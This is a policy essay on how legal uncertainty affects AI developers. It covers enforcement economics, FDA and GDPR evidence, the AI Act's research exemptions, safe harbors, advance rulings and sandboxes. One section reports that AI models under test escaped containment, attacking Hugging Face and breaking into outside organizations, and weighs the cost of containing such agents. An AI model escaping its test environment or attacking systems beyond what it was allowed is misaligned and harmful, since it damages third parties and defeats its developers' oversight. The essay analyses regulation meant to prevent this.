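If regulators punish every breach, the company spends 30. A clear rule might have required only 10, and the company would have spent that. If regulators punish one breach in ten, the company spends nothing and accepts the risk.

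The vague duty can produce the right result by accident, since the company spends 10 if regulators punish between 20 and 50 percent of breaches. Under a clear rule that requires 10, it spends 10 whenever they punish more than 10 percent. A clear rule is therefore more useful to a regulator with few staff.

Raising the fine is a less reliable remedy. Economists traditionally recommend dividing the fine by the chance of punishment, which here would raise it from 100 to 1,000. That would bring back the overspending, because the company would face the same expected costs as under full enforcement. A fine between 200 and 500 would lead the company to spend 10, but to identify that range the legislature would have to know how the company estimates its chances.

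Calfee and Craswell state the general condition in terms of risk. Let x be the risk a company creates, L(x) the expected harm to others, F(x) the probability that a court finds the company liable, and x* the level of risk that is best for society. If a liable company pays for all the harm, its gain from taking slightly more risk than x* is

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*),

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which harm and the chance of liability rise with risk. The part before the minus sign is the additional harm that the company expects not to pay for. The part after it is the cost of a greater chance of having to pay for everything. If the total is positive, the company takes too little care, and if it is negative, too much.

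Companies may therefore take too much care even if judges are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Calfee and Craswell also find that companies are most likely to take too little care when the ideal is to reduce a risk almost to zero. Legislators want the risk of an AI catastrophe to be close to zero. If developers think a court might tolerate much more risk than that, a vague duty may make them less careful than a clear one would.

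The effect of vagueness also depends on how sharply the penalty jumps at the moment of breach. If a liable company pays only for the harm beyond what the law allowed, a slight breach costs it very little, and vagueness leads it to take too little care rather than too much. A drafter can therefore reduce overspending by making fines rise with the seriousness of a breach. The regulator must then catch most breaches, or raise the fines to make up for the ones it misses.

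The same arithmetic explains why some companies ask for clear rules, even strict ones. With full enforcement, the company in the example expects the vague duty to cost it 40, so it would prefer a clear rule that required it to spend 35. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that large, well-advised corporations may accept less favorable rules if those rules are clear. In a 2017 summary under the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they explain that uncertainty harms firms when regulators are more likely to pursue larger violations. With weak enforcement, the company in the example would gain nothing from clarity, since it expects to lose 10 whether the rule is vague or clear.

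### What researchers have measured

To measure the effect of legal uncertainty, a researcher has to vary how clear a duty is while keeping the duty itself the same. The closest evidence comes from medical devices, which US companies can't sell without authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Like AI systems, devices vary a lot. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* quotes the economist Ariel Stern contrasting them with drugs, which are more alike and have been regulated for decades.

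*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first medical device of each new kind with later devices of the same kind. Approval took 34 percent (7.2 months) longer for the first devices, which implies about 28 months instead of 21. By a rough calculation, a delay that long adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

The first company to seek FDA approval for a new kind of device might wait longer because the FDA has to learn how the device works, or because neither side knows what an application should contain. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a study of medical software, takes this distinction from Stern, who found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was but fell once the FDA published objective guidelines. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting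 the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, Stern studied guidance on nine devices and found that later applicants got approval about 40 percent faster, or 6.1 months sooner.

Nine devices is a small sample. The FDA may also publish guidance once it understands a product well, in which case that familiarity would explain part of the gain. Still, the result suggests that a regulator can remove much of the delay without lowering its requirements. The finding applies best to AI laws that require approval before release, such as the proposed MONITOR Act.

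Uncertainty also seems to affect who is willing to go first. Smith School of Business reports that the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among the companies that followed them. A start-up may run out of money during an unexpected seven-month wait that a large company can survive.

Measuring the burden of the duty itself requires comparing strict requirements with lighter ones. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) examines cases in which the FDA deregulated some established types of device but not others. New technologies in the deregulated types increased in number and quality, especially among smaller firms, and more firms entered the market. These gains came mainly from lighter requirements, so better guidance alone would probably not have produced them.

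Most studies of new laws can't separate the cost of legal uncertainty from the cost of compliance. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, caused about a third of the apps to leave, and that launches of new apps then fell by half. But the GDPR introduced costly duties and vague terms, such as "appropriate" security measures, at the same time. Some developers may have left because they couldn't tell what the law required, and others because they thought complying would be too expensive.

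Evidence about AI law is weaker. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite a growing number of studies and surveys that link uncertainty about AI rules to hesitant investment and uneven preparation. Surveys can show that managers worry about uncertainty, but not how much they would have invested under a clearer rule. No one can yet measure the effect of the AI Act's main high-risk duties, because legislators postponed them to December 2027.

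### How much the EU expects to save

The European Commission estimated in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposal that simplifying the AI Act could save businesses, public authorities and the public between €297.2 million and €433.2 million.

The proposal's explanatory memorandum does not say how much of this comes from greater clarity. Many of the measures it lists lighten or remove a duty. For example, companies would no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, and some would not have to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk. Linking the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of standards was partly meant to increase clarity. The Commission also promised more than a dozen sets of guidelines, but listed them separately from the legislative changes.

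The estimate is therefore mostly evidence about the cost of duties. It also applies to the proposal, several parts of which Parliament and the Council changed before adopting it. A government that wants to claim savings from clarity should estimate them separately, for example by asking companies how much they spend on legal advice about a term and how much of that a published definition would save.

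### Whether the research exemption covers escaped agents

A current dispute shows how an unclear term can leave a law's scope uncertain. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased and still being tested, and Anthropic later reported that its Claude model had broken into three organizations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission's investigation of both companies, which could establish whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test.

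OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings might open that month or in January.

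The companies' best defense is Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around those two events (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). A model that its developer is still testing has arguably not reached either one.

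Article 2(8) does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as tests that a company runs outside a laboratory to gather data on whether a system works as intended and complies with the law. Hugging Face is a real-world platform, but OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that they believed they were running their tests in a closed environment.

The Commission has two main counterarguments. It told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must manage systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. It told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. A recital in the Act gives the second argument some support, because it excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes only if those processes are not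 essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and put into service only for scientific research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, reads this exemption narrowly, because a model that a company also plans to sell has more than one purpose. For what "scientific" might mean, Pistillo looks to EU chemicals law, which regulates research more lightly if it uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. By that comparison, a small experiment on why models deceive people would probably qualify, while work to improve the next product would not. An agent that has escaped its test environment is no longer under controlled conditions, but a court would not have to follow a definition from chemicals law.

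The Commission's view fits the Act's purpose better than its wording. If the exemption covered every accident before release, the duty to manage loss of control would not apply when a developer knows least about its model. But the EU Court of Justice held in *Könecke* (1984) that a penalty requires a clear legal basis, and "might count as placing on the market" is not very clear. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need an update if the exemption did cover every accident before release.

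The uncertainty already affects what it is worth spending on containment. Suppose a developer has annual sales of €40 billion, so the maximum fine, 3 percent of sales, is €1.2 billion. Better containment would reduce the chance of an escape from 10 percent to 2 percent a year. If the Act clearly applies and officials always impose the maximum, this saves the developer

0.08 × €1.2 billion = €96 million

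a year in expected fines. If there is only a 50 percent chance that the Act applies, it saves €48 million. A containment system that costs €60 million a year is worth buying in the first case but not in the second, unless the developer has other reasons to want it. The people who bear the cost of this uncertainty are therefore the owners of the systems that escaped agents attack, as well as the developer's lawyers and shareholders.

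Narrowing the exemption to close the gap could harm academic research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models alongside their papers, on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, may already be liable under the Act. A university group has fewer lawyers than OpenAI and might stop publishing rather than risk liability.

The Commission knew before these incidents that companies and researchers found the exemptions unclear. In its November 2025 proposal, it promised to prioritize guidance on both exemptions, with medicines and medical devices as examples. In September 2026, Lagodinsky was still asking the Commission to explain how the testing exemption applied to AI models.

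A drafter could avoid the dispute by leaving research exempt from most duties but requiring containment and incident reports for tests of models above a compute threshold, which would keep small university models exempt. These duties would apply before a test begins, so a developer would know whether the law covered it without waiting for an accident. The drafter should also specify whether an outside system counts as part of the test if its owner has given permission, because security researchers often test systems with the owner's permission.

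### Uncertainty without an AI law

Supporters of early rules reply that companies also face uncertainty without them. Participants in *Stuck in translation*, a study of digital health, named both a lack of relevant regulation and the complexity of existing regulation as major obstacles. AI systems are already subject to older laws that were not written with them in mind.

Copyright shows how expensive legal uncertainty can be. US law allows "fair use" of protected works, a standard Congress wrote into statute in 1976. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, two days apart, on whether developers could train models on books without permission. Both ruled for the developer on training, but for different reasons. Judge William Alsup compared training a model on books to teaching schoolchildren to write. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison and suggested that such training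 would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works. Alsup also held that Anthropic could not keep a library of pirated books. In September Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

Product liability could raise similar questions about escaped agents. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, but according to Gori, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. A court would then have to decide whether it is enough that the developer did not want the escape, or whether to examine what the developer did to prevent it. Even a complete exemption from the AI Act would therefore leave some companies unsure of their liability.

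In the United States, a developer may also face different duties in different states, although California and New York now use the same thresholds. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A company therefore has to consider what each state requires and whether the requirement will remain in force.

Emergency measures give the least notice. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an immediate block on ChatGPT under the GDPR, five years after that law began to apply. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after making changes to satisfy the authority. In a 2023 working paper, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days after the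 ban and then recovered, and that more Italians used tools to get around the block. The drop in output came from the suddenness of the ban as well as the restriction itself, since programmers who had been warned could have prepared an alternative.

The reply is a strong objection to the assumption that the law is predictable when there is no AI legislation, but it doesn't show that any particular AI law would help. A vague new duty leaves copyright suits, liability claims and emergency powers in place and adds another source of uncertainty. A new law reduces uncertainty only where it resolves a question that courts or officials would otherwise have to settle, for example by specifying which precautions protect a developer from a negligence claim.

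A company can anticipate a vague statute and budget for it, whereas a lawsuit or an emergency order may arrive years after the decisions that caused it. Large developers can set money aside for that risk, but a small one may not learn about it until its first court case, and may then have no money left to compensate the people it harmed.

### Tools that make a flexible rule more predictable

A *safe harbor* is a provision that treats a company as compliant, or protects it from a penalty, if it takes specified steps. In the earlier example, a safe harbor for companies that spend 10 on listed precautions would remove the reason to spend 30. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows the federal government's AI risk framework or a comparable one. The state's attorney general must also give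 companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

To write a safe harbor, someone has to know which precautions work. If nobody has characterized a capability, a list of precautions may shield companies from liability without reducing the danger. Drafters can reduce this risk by limiting the safe harbor to steps whose value is clear, such as testing, keeping records and reporting incidents. The safe harbor could also expire after two years, and a company should lose its protection if it knew its precautions were failing.

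In an *advance ruling*, a regulator tells a company whether a specific plan would comply before the company acts on it. The ruling should bind the regulator as long as the company described the facts accurately. A developer could ask whether its containment plan is good enough, or whether a modified model counts as a new one. The law should set a deadline for the answer so that the developer can plan around it. The AI Act's procedure for contesting systemic-risk status has no such deadline.

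Such a system has failed before in EU competition law. From 1962 companies could notify the Commission of agreements that might restrict competition and ask for an exemption. Within a few years the Commission had received tens of thousands of notifications, far more than its officials could examine. The officials answered most requests with informal letters that did not bind the courts, and the EU abolished the system in 2004. To avoid the same overload, the short-staffed AI Office would need to limit who can ask, charge a fee or answer only questions that affect several developers.

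If the regulator published its rulings with trade secrets removed, other companies could use each answer. Stern's results suggest this could save later applicants months. The first company to ask would still face the delay, so the regulator could offer it a faster answer or waive the fee.

A *notice period* gives companies time between learning about a duty and facing penalties for breaching it, like the year before the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models. It works well if officials use it to answer questions. If the guidance arrives on the last day, companies remain uncertain throughout the period and have no time to adapt. A company that cares only about fines may also do nothing until the period ends, so a notice period is a poor choice for a danger that could be irreversible.

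A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company test a product under a regulator's supervision, on agreed terms. Under the AI Act, companies that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith face no administrative fines for breaches of the Act during the trial, though they remain liable for damage to others. The Commission's 2025 proposal included an EU-wide sandbox, run by the AI Office, from 2028.

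Deckenbrunnen and colleagues see sandboxes as places where regulators and developers can work out together what an abstract requirement means in practice. That makes sandboxes more suitable for an uncharacterized capability than a safe harbor, which requires the meaning to be settled at the start. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also point out that legislators had to add many further provisions on sandboxes in the 2026 amendment, so the sandbox rules have also been uncertain.

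In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues studied a sandbox that the United Kingdom opened to financial technology companies in 2016. They compared companies that entered at different times and found that entry increased capital raised by 15 percent and the probability of raising any capital by 50 percent. Investors may have welcomed the clearer rules or taken the regulator's acceptance as a sign of quality. The study measured funding and survival rather than safety, and a payment app that fails in a trial does limited damage. A sandbox for a model that can attack other computers would need strict technical containment as well as a supervisor.

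The table applies these tools to three choices that a drafter is likely to consider when a capability is poorly understood.

| Drafting choice | Uncertainty it creates | Who bears it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Whether the duty will still exist in a few years | Companies planning long-lived safeguards, independent testers, and people who rely on the protection | Notice of renewal or expiry at least a year ahead; a safe harbor for companies that keep following the old rule while a new one starts |
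| Delegated standards | What the duty requires until the standard arrives, and how later versions will change it | Small developers most, because they have fewer lawyers and engineers to interpret the duty | A temporary safe harbor based on a short official specification; published advance rulings; a notice period that starts when the standard appears |
| Capability trigger | Whether a model will reach the threshold once training is finished, and whether officials will accept the test | The developer and its investors before release; the public if the test misses a danger | Advance rulings on the test plan; supervised trials in a sandbox; a short notice period for paperwork, but none for urgent safeguards |
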